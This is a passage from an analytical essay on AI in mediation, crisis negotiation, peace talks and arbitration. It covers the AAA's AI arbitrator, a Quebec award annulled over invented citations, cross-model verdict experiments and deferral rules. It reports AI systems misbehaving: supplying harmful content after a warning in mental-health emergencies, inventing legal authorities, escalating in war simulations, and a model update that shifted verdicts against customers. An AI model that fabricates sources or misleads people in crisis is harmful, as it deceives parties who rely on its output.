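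In shuttle mediation, an AI could hold two private chats and carry proposals between them, but the trial tested much more than carrying messages. Specialists screened every parent and excluded cases that needed emergency intervention. The parents sat in a court building, and the mediators could stop when something seemed wrong. In the video sessions, mediators spoke to one or both parents alone in 72 percent of cases, sometimes because a parent was behaving badly. An AI that relays offers to Ruth in her kitchen while Sam waits in the hall would use the same format without these protections. Under trained staff, it might reasonably draft proposals or keep track of terms, but a person would still have to decide whether the talks should happen.

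### Crisis and hostage negotiation

A father barricades himself and his daughter inside the family home and threatens to kill them both. Wells, in *Transitions in Negotiation*, uses this case to explain how a police negotiator works. The father is probably in no state to weigh offers, so the negotiator doesn't begin with any. *Crisis Hostage Negotiation* describes the method that the FBI's negotiators developed, the Behavioral Change Stairway Model, which has five stages:

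1. Active listening, which shows the father that someone is following what he says.
2. Empathy with what he feels.
3. Rapport, as he begins to trust the negotiator.
4. Influence, when he is ready to consider a suggestion.
5. A change in behaviour, such as letting his daughter leave.

Meanwhile the negotiator plays for time and gathers information for the police outside. In the original account, each stage has to succeed before the next can begin. An article from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, questions this, because experienced negotiators sometimes see an early chance to influence someone and take it. A model that had learned the stages as a fixed sequence might keep reflecting the father's feelings back to him when he was ready to open the door.

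Language models can write patient, empathetic messages, so they might manage the first stages. The job gets harder when the father asks for something. Suppose he offers to let his daughter go if the armed officers move back from the window. The negotiator often can't order this personally, but can get an answer from the commander, make a promise the police will keep, and be there when the father comes out. An AI could also relay the commander's answer, but it isn't allowed to commit the police to anything on its own. If it invents a concession to keep him calm, he may discover the lie while he still has the gun. No one can correct that mistake later, whereas eBay could correct a wrongful strike.

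Models have also been unreliable with people in crisis. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) compared how safely five models responded to mental health emergencies and found large differences. Some replies opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful content. Newer models may well do better, but a police force would need evidence from the kinds of emergency it handles before relying on one.

Training is a much safer use. Morgan and Harfield (2026), in *Talk Them and Walk Them*, explore how police negotiator training prepares people to de-escalate a crisis. AI can play the other person in practice conversations. Police Magazine's *First Look* (2025) describes a simulator in which trainees talk to an AI character, and *VicSim* (2025) describes a language model that plays a victim. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) makes a wider case for this kind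 of practice. If a simulated character behaves implausibly, the trainee learns a bad habit, but an instructor can correct it before anyone is in danger.

Advising a negotiator during a call is a role between training negotiators and negotiating directly. An AI could search the father's earlier calls for his sister's name, or suggest a sentence that the negotiator is free to ignore. It might also point out when a conversation is nearing a turning point, which is the subject of *Hanging in the Balance* (2025), a study of crisis counselling. But the negotiator has very little time to check such advice, so an AI that is usually right may end up choosing the negotiator's words. A police force could limit the AI to supplying facts at first and test its suggestions in exercises.

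### Peace talks

International mediators deal with parties that have armies and may be fighting while they talk. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) sets out what a mediator needs, including impartiality, inclusivity and the parties' consent.

Warring parties rarely consent to talks all at once. A rebel group may agree to discuss prisoners before it will discuss disarming, signal its interest through a back channel, then split, with one faction leaving the talks. The mediator has to judge whether enough parties have agreed for talks to begin, and whether those left out could wreck them. A mistake could start new fighting, so someone with political responsibility should make that judgement.

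Impartial mediators treat the parties fairly and have no material interest in the outcome, but they still hold to principles. UN mediators can't endorse an amnesty for genocide or war crimes, even if both sides want one. An AI could apply that rule as firmly as a human mediator, but it would have more trouble showing that it has no stake in the outcome, because a company in some country built it. A commander whose enemies get their weapons from that country probably won't believe the AI is fair. Mediators who can't stay impartial are supposed to hand over to someone else, and an AI should meet at least that standard.

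The guidance also calls for a mediator with "seniority and gravitas" to match the conflict. Seniority matters partly because it earns respect, and partly because it gives an envoy access to governments that can offer aid, send monitors or threaten sanctions. A militia that gives up its weapons needs to believe that someone will act if the other side attacks. The envoy's power to offer that assurance comes from states, and in principle the UN could back an AI's promises in the same way. But UN officials would have to approve each promise, so the parties would be relying on those officials, who would be doing the most important part of the job.

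The need for secrecy is another obstacle to using AI as a mediator. A leader who has sworn never to negotiate may explore a ceasefire only if his own fighters don't hear of it. *Machine Learning for Mediation in Armed Conflicts* (2021) lists leaks among the dangers of digital technology for peacemaking. If the mediator is a commercial chatbot, a copy of the leader's offer may be stored on a company's servers, where hackers or a government might reach it. Running the model on computers controlled by the mediation team would reduce the risk, though an intelligence service will try to break into those too.

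AI has helped most with inclusivity. Armed groups don't necessarily speak for the public, and the UN warns that talks between them alone can suggest that violence is rewarded. But an envoy can't sit down with a thousand people. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) cites a UN "digital dialogue" with 1,000 Libyans in 2021 and similar work in Yemen and Iraq. The UN worked with Remesh, an American company whose software processes large online conversations as they happen, according to *Supporting peace negotiations in the Yemen war through machine learning* (2022). An envoy can use these dialogues to learn what people would accept and bring that into the negotiations.

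These dialogues reach only people who are online and feel safe enough to answer. They miss families without electricity, and people living under a militia may write what the militia would like to read. The results also depend on who is invited. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) brought together Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, who had already chosen to work for peace. Agreement among them shows what is possible, but not what either public would accept.

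Simulations can help a mediator prepare, provided nobody treats them as forecasts. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models ran countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict. Every model escalated at first, and none had de-escalated by the end. In later tests, the amount of escalation depended heavily on the model and on the country it was playing. If an envoy rehearses a ceasefire proposal with such a model and it responds with an attack, that may reflect the model's own tendencies more than how the general it is imitating would act.

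### When the alternative is nobody

Some victims would rather tell a chatbot than a person. Lyu and colleagues note that survivors already take their situations to chatbots. Ruth might type what she would never say to a court official, especially if she expects the official to doubt her. In Australia, services that support migrant and refugee women report that abusers sometimes interpret for their partners and so control what the police hear. A chatbot that speaks the woman's own language lets her describe her situation without him. But it may also protect her less in that language, as the gap between English and Chinese replies showed. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) reports a pilot trial with Afghan women, for whom human help can be particularly hard to reach.

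This is a good argument for letting an AI listen, explain what coercive control is and help Ruth find an advocate, but not for letting the same AI mediate between her and Sam. She may want to talk to a machine because it has no connection to him, which would no longer be true if it also carried his offers. The AI should also warn her, before she says much, that he might find the conversation on her phone.

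An AI that refuses to negotiate should still respond. If the barricaded father opens a chatbot before the police arrive, the AI should keep listening, encourage him to let his daughter leave, and try to connect him with a human. It should tell him plainly that it can't promise anything on behalf of the police.

The hardest counter-case is a local conflict that no mediator will enter. Two villages may be shooting at each other over a well. If both ask an AI to carry proposals and draft a truce, it would be hard to justify leaving them with nothing, though how to weigh a poor mediator against none is a separate question. A truce about who draws water on which days could work without a guarantor, because each village can see whether the other keeps to it. The AI would have to tell both villages that it can't protect anyone, enforce the terms or promise secrecy. It should be far more reluctant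 to draft a deal in which one village gives up its guns first.

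## Binding decisions by arbitrators and judges

An AI that carries offers between two villages binds nobody, because either village can reject them. People who go to arbitration agree in advance to accept the decision. If an arbitrator decides that a contractor owes a roofer $40,000, a court will normally order the contractor to pay, even if the arbitrator misread the law. In the best-known attempt to bring AI into arbitration, a person still signs every decision.

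### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that has administered more than eight million cases since 1926, opened what it calls an AI arbitrator. Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, describes it as the first time a major arbitral institution has let parties choose one. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the service began with construction disputes between two parties who both opted in and did without a hearing. The association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards, as the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025) explains, and refined it with examples that experts had labelled. (Two lawyers writing in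 Law360 (2025) put the number of cases at about 1,400.)

Suppose the roofer wants to use it against the contractor, who says the roof leaks. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) and its later description of the software, the case goes like this:

1. The roofer files the claim and pays $2,500. The contractor has ten business days to agree to the process, and the roofer gets the money back if the contractor refuses.
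2. The roofer sends in arguments and evidence, the contractor responds, and the roofer may reply. Each of these stages lasts ten business days.
3. The AI summarises what both sides have submitted, and they can correct the summaries.
4. The AI identifies the key issues and analyses them. A human arbitrator reviews and comments on this work.
5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons.
6. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it, normally within five business days after the parties have given their feedback.

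After that, the arbitrator can correct a clerical or arithmetical error but can't reconsider the claims. The AI also picks the arbitrator from the association's roster. The risk in this is limited because the association replaces an arbitrator if a party objects on grounds such as bias.

It is less clear who decides the case. Under the rules, the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", which the arbitrator then reviews, validates and finalises. *AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's current page for customers, states that the system does not make case decisions on its own and that a human always decides. Both descriptions can be accurate, but an arbitrator who starts from a finished draft works differently from one who starts from the file. The parties never see the draft or the AI's analysis of the key issues, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator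 rewrote the draft or only skimmed it. This makes human-washing easier, even if nobody intends it.

Five business days is enough time to read the file in a small roofing dispute, and far more than the five minutes Nevada planned for its benefits referees. Money may be a tighter limit, because the $2,500 has to cover both the association's fees and the arbitrator's pay, and that doesn't buy many hours of an experienced construction lawyer's time. Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* points out that the human safeguard works only if arbitrators examine the underlying material and don't just follow the AI.

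The American Arbitration Association's software is designed to make them do this by requiring feedback on each key issue before the arbitrator can go on to the sums of money. But the association's *Release Notes* from July 2026 record that the developers had to fix a fault that let arbitrators skip this step. The notes also list remaining faults, including a screen that could wrongly indicate that the claimant had submitted no position statement. The association asked users who saw this to get in touch so that it could confirm the arbitrator had everything. An arbitrator who relied on the screen instead of reading the original documents might miss the mistake.

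The association has since opened the service to other commercial disputes. As of July 2026, the service took only claims for money and did not offer binding arbitration in California. The parties can also choose a non-binding award at the start. A separate Resolution Simulator lets one side test its case in private. No human has to sign the simulator's answer, because it only helps the user decide whether to settle.

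Few results have been reported. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) notes that the system had not produced its first award by March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it. A contractor who expects to lose has little reason to agree to a faster decision. The association's page cites "early results" of cases that end 20 to 25 percent sooner and cost at least 35 percent less. But Law360 reported the same figures as expectations in December 2025, so they can hardly come from many finished cases. The figures also don't measure the quality of the awards. An outsider could learn more from how often arbitrators change the draft, and in what direction.

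In *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator* (June 2026), the American Arbitration Association promises to preserve "the human judgment that gives the process legitimacy". By this account, the legitimacy of the process comes from the person who signs the decision, so it depends on how thoroughly that person reviews it.

### An award that rested on invented cases

On 22 April 2026, in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because of reasoning that an AI had generated. It is the first publicly reported annulment on that ground, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*.

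ARIHQ is an association of private facilities that house and care for adults in Quebec's public health system. In 2018 it signed an agreement with the health ministry that covered its members' payments and provided for arbitration of any disputes. One member, Centre de Santé Osman, later claimed about C$1,225,000 in back pay from the health authority, which refused. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the agreement gave a facility 90 days to file a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ filed one nearly three years after the refusal.

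The sole arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing in July 2025. He ruled that the deadline was valid and dismissed the claim without considering whether the authority owed the money. ARIHQ and Osman then tried to look up the sources he had cited. They could not find a scholarly article he attributed to a Professor Frédéric Bachand. Three court decisions he cited did not exist, and Quebec's legal information service confirmed that an arbitral award he cited was also fictitious.

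They asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul his award on two grounds. The first was that the 90-day deadline unlawfully cut short the three years that Quebec's civil code gives people to sue. The court rejected this argument without deciding whether it was correct. The court was reviewing the award, not hearing an appeal, so a legal mistake would not have been enough to annul it.

The second ground was that Jeanniot had not followed the procedure the parties had agreed on. According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, the court reasoned that parties to arbitration choose their arbitrator and can expect that person to analyse the dispute and give reasons. The arbitrator must also keep the deliberations secret and may not delegate the decision. In his legal analysis, Jeanniot relied only on invented authorities and sources the parties had put forward. The court concluded that he had probably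 given up part of his power to decide. It found the fictitious cases sufficient evidence that he had used AI and did not require expert testimony.

The breach of procedure was serious enough to justify annulment because the invented decisions were central to the reasoning, and a party could reasonably think that Jeanniot might have changed his mind if he had checked them. The court ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator within 60 days. The new arbitrator may well dismiss the claim again, since ARIHQ's notice was almost three years late.

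Jeanniot gave Global Arbitration Review a different account. He said he had written the award himself, from his own assessment of the facts and the contract, and had only then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he admitted he hadn't checked. If that is true, the AI did not decide the case in any ordinary sense, and "delegation" is a slightly odd name for what went wrong. But the award would still be flawed, because the cited authorities had played no part in his decision, so the parties received reasons that were not the real ones. Tasioulas worried that an AI would give such reasons, though in this case a person gave them with an AI's help.

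A modest limit on the tool's role could have prevented this. An AI should refuse to supply a citation that it can't trace to a document, but it doesn't need to refuse to look for authorities that support a conclusion the arbitrator has already reached. It can search a real database, report what it finds on both sides, and say so if it finds nothing.

### What the Quebec court did not forbid

The court accepted that AI can legitimately help legal professionals with some of their work, and it did not ban arbitrators from using it. Arbitration Matters gives research, document review, translation and help with drafting as examples. The court compared AI tools with law clerks, who may support a decision-maker as long as the decision-maker remains responsible for the reasoning. It also did not hold that every false citation invalidates an award. The award might have stood if Jeanniot had checked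 his sources, or if the invented ones had concerned a side issue.

The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators goes further, advising arbitrators not to assign AI any legal research or analysis that could influence their decisions. This standard is difficult to meet because almost any research worth doing could influence a decision. It is also hard to reconcile with the American Arbitration Association's service, in which an AI analyses the whole case.

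The roofer and the contractor agreed to that analysis, whereas ARIHQ and Santé Québec had agreed to have Michel Jeanniot decide. Arbitration Matters infers that parties could choose to hand some or all of the decision to an AI, and would then find it hard to have the award annulled for that reason. The court did not have such a case before it, so this is a commentator's reading, but it follows naturally from the court's emphasis on what the parties chose.

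The ruling will also catch only careless arbitrators. Another arbitrator could paste both sides' submissions into a chatbot, adopt its conclusion without reading the file, and check that every case it cites is real. That arbitrator would have delegated far more than Jeanniot says he did, but the award would look flawless. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without such glaring errors. Invented citations have become rarer as tools have begun to search real databases, so courts will probably see less of this evidence, however much arbitrators rely on AI. A record of the arbitrator's prompts and the AI's answers would be better evidence. Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep one, partly for their own protection.

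In an earlier American case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer who had lost an arbitration against the video game company Valve accused the arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute and of combining claims without consent. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that a federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. The case raised no question of federal law, and the amount in dispute was below the $75,000 that would have let the court hear it anyway, so the court did not rule on the arbitrator's use of AI.

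An American court might also be more forgiving than the one in Quebec. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award. English law is somewhere in between. According to Mayer Brown, the losing party must show that the arbitrator might well have reached a different conclusion without the irregularity. ARIHQ could have found this difficult to show with a notice that late.

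### Whether an American court would enforce an AI's award

Suppose the roofer and the contractor agree to let an AI decide with no human involved, and the contractor loses and won't pay. If a human arbitrator had made the award, the roofer could ask a court to confirm it under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. The court would turn the award into a judgment unless the contractor proved one of a few defects, such as corruption or partiality. American lawyers disagree about whether an AI's decision qualifies for this, and no court has ruled on the question.

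The law professor Imre Szalai thinks it does. As Evans quotes him, the Act takes a "flexible, open approach" to what arbitration means, to promote the parties' autonomy. Szalai has also studied how the Act came about. Merchants' organisations pushed for it because they wanted disputes settled quickly and cheaply by whatever method they chose, and AI now offers them an even quicker and cheaper one. The Supreme Court has repeatedly said that arbitration is a matter of consent. If the roofer and the contractor knew what they were agreeing to, a judge who refuses to enforce the result overrides their choice.

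Evans (2026), a Boston lawyer, disagrees in *The Silicon Arbiter*. He or she accepts that people can validly agree to let an AI settle their dispute, just as they can agree to flip a coin or ask an astrologer. They may then owe each other whatever the contract says. But the result would not be an arbitral award, and a court could not confirm it under the Act. The roofer would have to sue for breach of contract, the kind of lawsuit arbitration was supposed to avoid.

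Evans argues mainly from the wording of the Federal Arbitration Act. The Supreme Court reads old statutes according to what their words ordinarily meant when Congress passed them, and in 1925 an arbitrator was a human being. The grounds on which a court can throw out an award also support this reading, because they include corruption and misconduct, which are things people are guilty of. In *Hall Street v. Mattel*, the Supreme Court held that parties may not add to the Act's grounds for reviewing an award, and Evans infers that they may not agree to redefine "arbitrator" either.

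The inference from *Hall Street* is plausible but not compelling. Parties who ask for extra review want a judge to do more work than Congress provided for, while parties who appoint an AI are only choosing who decides before the case gets to court. The argument from 1925 also has a gap. Everyone who used the word "arbitrator" then had humans in mind, but that may be only because there was nobody else to appoint. Evans considers a version of this objection. A dictionary from 1920 would have defined a chef as a person, yet we might accept that a robot that cooks does a chef's job. He answers that cooking is physical, whereas an arbitrator has to judge what is reasonable or fair, and that an AI only simulates such judgment.

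He wants a conclusion that does not depend on how capable AI becomes or on philosophical objections to it. But in his reply to the chef example, he stops arguing from the text and relies on a disputed claim about what AI can do. That reply will not persuade someone who thinks a language model can judge fairness, and the textual argument would be stronger without it.

Evans also argues from the right to a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court required "an opportunity to be heard at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner". He doubts that a hearing before an AI is meaningful, since nobody is there to hear. He concedes that the Constitution mostly leaves private arbitration alone, but thinks it applies when a court uses the state's power to enforce the award. *Goldberg* was about officials who cut off people's welfare payments, and those people had not agreed to anything, unlike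 the roofer and the contractor. Whether those two can waive the right to a hearing depends partly on whether a hearing requires a mind, so the philosophical arguments for a human judge matter here too.

Dimitrios Ioannidis, whom Evans cites, argues that federal law doesn't prohibit AI arbitrators and that the parties should decide whether to use one. Horton agrees with Evans that the Act covers only decisions by a person, but he concludes that each state may then decide whether to allow what he calls robot arbitration. On Horton's view, the roofer could have an enforceable award in one state and only a contract claim in another.

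In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill to bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the Assembly. Horton warned that a complete ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law, which stops states from interfering with arbitration's fundamental features. A rule against delegation is narrower, since arbitrators could still use AI for research.

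Evans does not object to the American Arbitration Association's service, because a person makes the final decision. He lists signs that this person is really deciding: the arbitrator has the evidence and expertise to assess the AI's analysis, is free to reject it, and takes personal responsibility for the result. If the arbitrator only looks for obvious errors, lacks the time to do more, or works for an institution that discourages disagreement with the AI, the AI has in effect replaced the arbitrator. The association's service, as described, passes this test. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* still warns that a losing party might argue that the arbitrator exceeded their powers by relying on the tool, and a court would then have to find out what happened during those five business days.

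If Congress wanted to allow decisions by AI alone, Evans thinks it should require specific consent, and a clause buried in a standard contract would not count. He also thinks it should require explanations that a court can review, tests for bias, and a rule on who is liable. Congress might also reserve some disputes, such as employment discrimination claims, for humans. These conditions would be worth having even if Szalai is right about the current law, because his argument depends on the parties knowing what they have agreed to.

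### Countries that require a natural person

French law is more explicit. Article 1450 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person, meaning a human being, to act as an arbitrator. If the parties name a company, it can only organise the arbitration. Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands also require arbitrators to be natural persons. Lawmakers probably wrote these rules with companies in mind, but the wording excludes software just as clearly.

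| Jurisdiction | Can an AI be the arbitrator? |
|---|---|
| France, Spain, Portugal, Netherlands | No, under rules that require a natural person |
| England | No express rule, but the 1996 Act assumes that an arbitrator can die |
| United States (federal law) | Disputed, and untested in court |
| Quebec | Undecided, though an arbitrator may not hand over a decision that the parties entrusted to them |

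The English Arbitration Act of 1996 makes an arbitrator's authority "personal" and ends it on "his death". This wording could suggest that Parliament meant arbitrators to be human, or the provision on death might just never apply to an AI. Arbitration Matters reports that the Master of the Rolls, one of England's most senior judges, has questioned how impartial and independent an AI arbitrator would be, but still regards the parties' autonomy as the guiding principle.

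A natural-person rule is easy to apply and protects people who did not read the contract, but it doesn't ensure that the person does the work. Jeanniot would satisfy the rule, and so would anyone who signs a draft without reading it. Mayer Brown thinks that French courts could annul an award if the AI had decided the case and the arbitrator had only signed. Those courts would face the same problem of proof as any other court. The French rule is also among the provisions on domestic arbitration, so its effect on international cases is less certain.

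These differences matter when an award has to be enforced abroad. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in most countries enforce arbitral awards made in other countries. They can refuse if the procedure departed from what the parties had agreed, a ground that Wolters Kluwer compares to the one used in Quebec, but this would not help a party who had agreed to an AI arbitrator. A court can also refuse to enforce an award that violates its own country's public policy, and a court in Paris or Madrid might decide that an award made without a human arbitrator does so. A company that agrees to an AI arbitrator because it is cheap may therefore be unable to enforce the award in the country where the other side keeps its money.

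### The same 99 claims before different models

Human arbitrators differ, so companies spend a good deal of money on choosing the right one. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports an experiment suggesting that companies would have similar reasons to choose the right AI. Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean took 99 complaints from customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Most concerned problems such as unauthorised withdrawals or failed transfers. Lemon had sent these complaints to Kleros, an online platform that pays randomly selected members of the public to act as jurors. The researchers gave three AI models the same files and rules that the jurors had used.

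| Model | For the customer | For the company |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

Opus 4.7 came closer than ChatGPT to the human jurors' decisions. Its successor reached the same decision as Opus 4.7 in 88 of the 99 cases. In ten of the other eleven, the successor ruled for the company where Opus 4.7 had ruled for the customer. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this lopsided would occur only about once in 85 attempts, so the shift was probably not due to the randomness in how models generate text.

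In one of the changed cases, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card that had been unused since 2022. Lemon had no evidence that the customer had authorised it. The older model took this as a good sign of fraud and found for the customer. The newer one accepted that Lemon's defence was weak, but held that the customer still had to prove the claim and that someone could have stolen the card details from another company. It applied this stricter view of the burden of proof fairly consistently, including in the one case that moved in the customer's favour.

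Nobody knows the correct decisions in the 99 cases, so the newer model may have been the better judge, and a strict lawyer could prefer it. But a software update would have made Lemon's customers lose ten cases they had previously won, with no change in the rules or evidence. Lemon would also have had a reason to install that update quickly. People already distrust arbitration when one party supplies the list of arbitrators. A company that picks the model to judge its own customers' complaints does much the same thing, but the customers are less likely to notice.

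Ast, George and Dean suggest that the parties should know which model and version decides their case and be able to object to it. This seems right, and it would take very little work. An institution could also rerun a set of old cases whenever it changes the model, then publish how many results changed and in whose favour. The American Arbitration Association could do this with its past construction awards, though it would have to leave out any it used for training.

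Their larger proposal is a panel of several models, perhaps dozens, whose different leanings would cancel out. They compare it to the juries of ancient Athens. They also have a commercial interest in the idea. Ast founded Kleros and runs it, George directs its research, and Dean sits on its supervisory board. Kleros sells decisions by panels of people, so the proposal is roughly an AI version of what the company already offers. The data are public, so others can check the counts.

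Even so, the counts give the proposal little support. A panel cancels out its members' leanings only if they go in different directions. Of these three models, one was the closest match to the human jurors, and the other two favoured the company more than it did. If the three had voted on each claim, a majority could have found for the customer in at most seven of the 99 cases, half as many as Opus 4.7 alone. If companies train models on similar text in similar ways, adding more of them to the panel would make the result steadier but not fairer. Newer models may lean differently, so a court or company that wants to use them would have to run the test again.

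### Judges and the EU AI Act

Szalai's argument from consent does not extend to courts, since people can't turn down the judge they are given. Official rules for judges also tend to be stricter. The Canadian Judicial Council forbids judges to delegate decisions to any computer program, and the Quebec court relied on that rule. In April 2025 a working group at the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, called human control over decisions indispensable.

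Courts may still consult an algorithm, under conditions. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required judges to receive written warnings about the limits of risk scores. According to Evans, the warnings had to mention that the scores rely on data about groups and were not designed to determine how severe a sentence should be. An AI that drafts rulings could likewise disclose its limits to the judge, for instance by marking which findings rest on disputed evidence. It should also disclose them to the parties, who may have to decide whether to appeal.

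The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classifies AI as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. High-risk systems are permitted but carry duties, including human oversight, transparency and record-keeping. The class also covers AI "used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution" if the outcome has legal effects for the parties, so Mondaq expects the duties to extend to automated decisions in arbitration. A log of what the AI drafted and what the arbitrator changed would give the parties to an American AI arbitration evidence they currently lack.

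The high-risk class excludes tools for purely administrative court tasks, such as removing names from judgments or assigning staff. Mediation tools are harder to classify. An AI that schedules Ruth and Sam's sessions is plainly not high-risk. But an AI that tells them how a court would divide the house is applying the law to their facts, and the agreement they sign afterwards has legal effects. A cautious provider would therefore assume that the duties apply.

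Under the Act as passed in 2024, the duties for this class would begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The later date applies only if that amendment is in force, so a court or arbitration centre that wants to use such a system has to check the amended text before relying on the extra time.

The high-risk classification also depends on what the provider intends the system for. Software sold for drafting awards clearly falls within it. But if an arbitrator privately asks a general-purpose chatbot to decide a case, the chatbot's maker may never have intended that use, and the duties on high-risk systems might then not apply to the maker. In that situation, how the chatbot responds to the request matters a great deal.

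## Choosing between refusing, handing over and carrying on

An AI mediator needs a rule for deciding whether someone else would handle a case better, a question a human mediator can ask when a couple's talks go badly. The best-developed rule comes from research on classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, such as scans with and without a tumour. In 1970 Chow studied how much more accurate a classifier becomes when it can decline the hardest cases.

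### The deferral rule

Chow's rule sets a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed penalty, *c*, for declining to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that, for a yes-or-no question, the program should answer only if its confidence is above 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, it should answer only when it is more than 80 percent sure.

The fixed cost ignores who takes the case next. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, imagine a program that looks for melanoma and is bad at spotting a type without pigment. Chow's rule would have it pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting that type, the program should decide despite its doubts. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that a system makes the fewest errors if the program defers whenever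 the expert is likelier to be right. They also allow for a cost of asking the expert. An AI should therefore hand over if:

AI's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of handing over

The expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it does. For example, an AI might screen couples for coercion before mediation. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI misses 40 percent of coerced cases and a human screener misses 15 percent. Each miss does 100 units of harm, handing over does 1 unit, and *p* is the chance that the couple's case involves coercion.

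| Who screens | Expected loss | If *p* is 2% | If *p* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 40*p* | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| A person | 15*p* + 1 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Nobody | 100*p* | 2.0 | 10.0 |

The AI should hand over once *p* passes 4 percent, the point at which 40*p* exceeds 15*p* + 1. That threshold is low, given how common violence is among couples in family mediation. Violence and coercion are not the same, but on these figures an AI would have to hand over the screening of nearly every separating couple, including those who seem calm.

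The threshold depends heavily on how much better the person is. If the AI improved until it missed only 20 percent of coerced cases, the threshold would rise to 20 percent. If it missed fewer than the person did, it should never hand over, at least as far as this sum goes. (The sum ignores false alarms, which would keep some couples out of a mediation that was safe for them.)

### When no person is available

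Suppose Ruth and Sam log in on a Sunday night when no screener is on duty. The AI can only carry on or refuse, and the better choice depends on what the couple would do after a refusal. If they would settle everything by themselves, nobody would ask about abuse, and any coercion would go unnoticed. At a 10 percent chance of coercion, the AI should hand over if a screener is available (2.5 against 4), but carry on if the couple would otherwise settle alone (4 against 10).

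The answer changes again if, after a refusal, the couple would leave everything as it is until their court date. Suppose this delay counts as a loss of 3 but puts nobody in danger. The AI should then refuse if 40*p* is greater than 3, which means *p* is above 7.5 percent. So before refusing, an AI should find out what the couple would do next.

The same comparison applies to the two villages shooting at each other over a well. A poor mediator is better than none if the shooting would otherwise continue, but not if its mistake could leave one village disarmed and defenceless.

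The rule takes the absence of a person as given, although somebody may have caused it. A mediation service that dismisses its screeners can truthfully tell the AI that nobody is available, and the sum will then favour carrying on. Carrying on may be right for Ruth and Sam on Sunday night, but we should judge the service against what it could have offered if it had kept its screeners.

### What the sum leaves out

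Chow's rule needs an accurate value for *p*, but an AI has only an estimate. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of this research, warns that the rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are estimates. An AI that puts the chance of coercion at 3 percent when it is really 10 percent will carry on when it should hand over.

Somebody also has to set these figures, and the person harmed by a wrong choice may have no say. A miss would harm Ruth, while the service pays the screener. If the service set the cost of handing over at 10 instead of 1, the threshold would rise from 4 to 40 percent, and Ruth would never know. A service should publish the figures it uses, or at least let people who work with victims of abuse challenge them.

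Nobody can calculate an error rate for many decisions in a dispute, such as where two children should sleep on Wednesdays, because there is no list of past cases with correct answers. Without such a list, a program can't learn from past cases when to defer.

In some roles an AI's accuracy doesn't matter, because only a person's decision is valid. Under French law an arbitrator must be a human being, so an award by an AI alone would be invalid even if the AI never made a mistake. This requirement is a constraint, so the benefits of using an AI can't outweigh it. Even if no human arbitrator is free this month, the parties have to wait or settle.

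Similarly, an AI needs Sam's consent to mediate, even if there is evidence that it outperforms people. If Sam refuses, though, he can later change his mind, while the parties to a French arbitration can't waive the law. Where the law is unsettled, as it is for AI awards in the United States, the risk that a court won't enforce the award is a drawback to weigh like any other. The roofer and the contractor could decide to take that risk if somebody explained it to them.

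People who disagree about AI judges often disagree about whether the requirement for a human judge is a constraint or one consideration to weigh against others. Volokh would assess an AI judge by its output, so he weighs the requirement against everything else, while someone who thinks Ruth is owed a judge who can answer for the ruling treats it as a constraint. I think it is reasonable to treat the requirement as a constraint when a law or a party's refusal imposes it, and to ask for an argument in other cases, because every constraint leaves some people with no one to help them.

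### Whether language models know when to defer

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight language models on decisions such as approving loans and moderating comments. They assumed that the person who takes over is always right. A model should then act only if its chance of being correct is at least:

1 − (cost of asking a person ÷ cost of an error)

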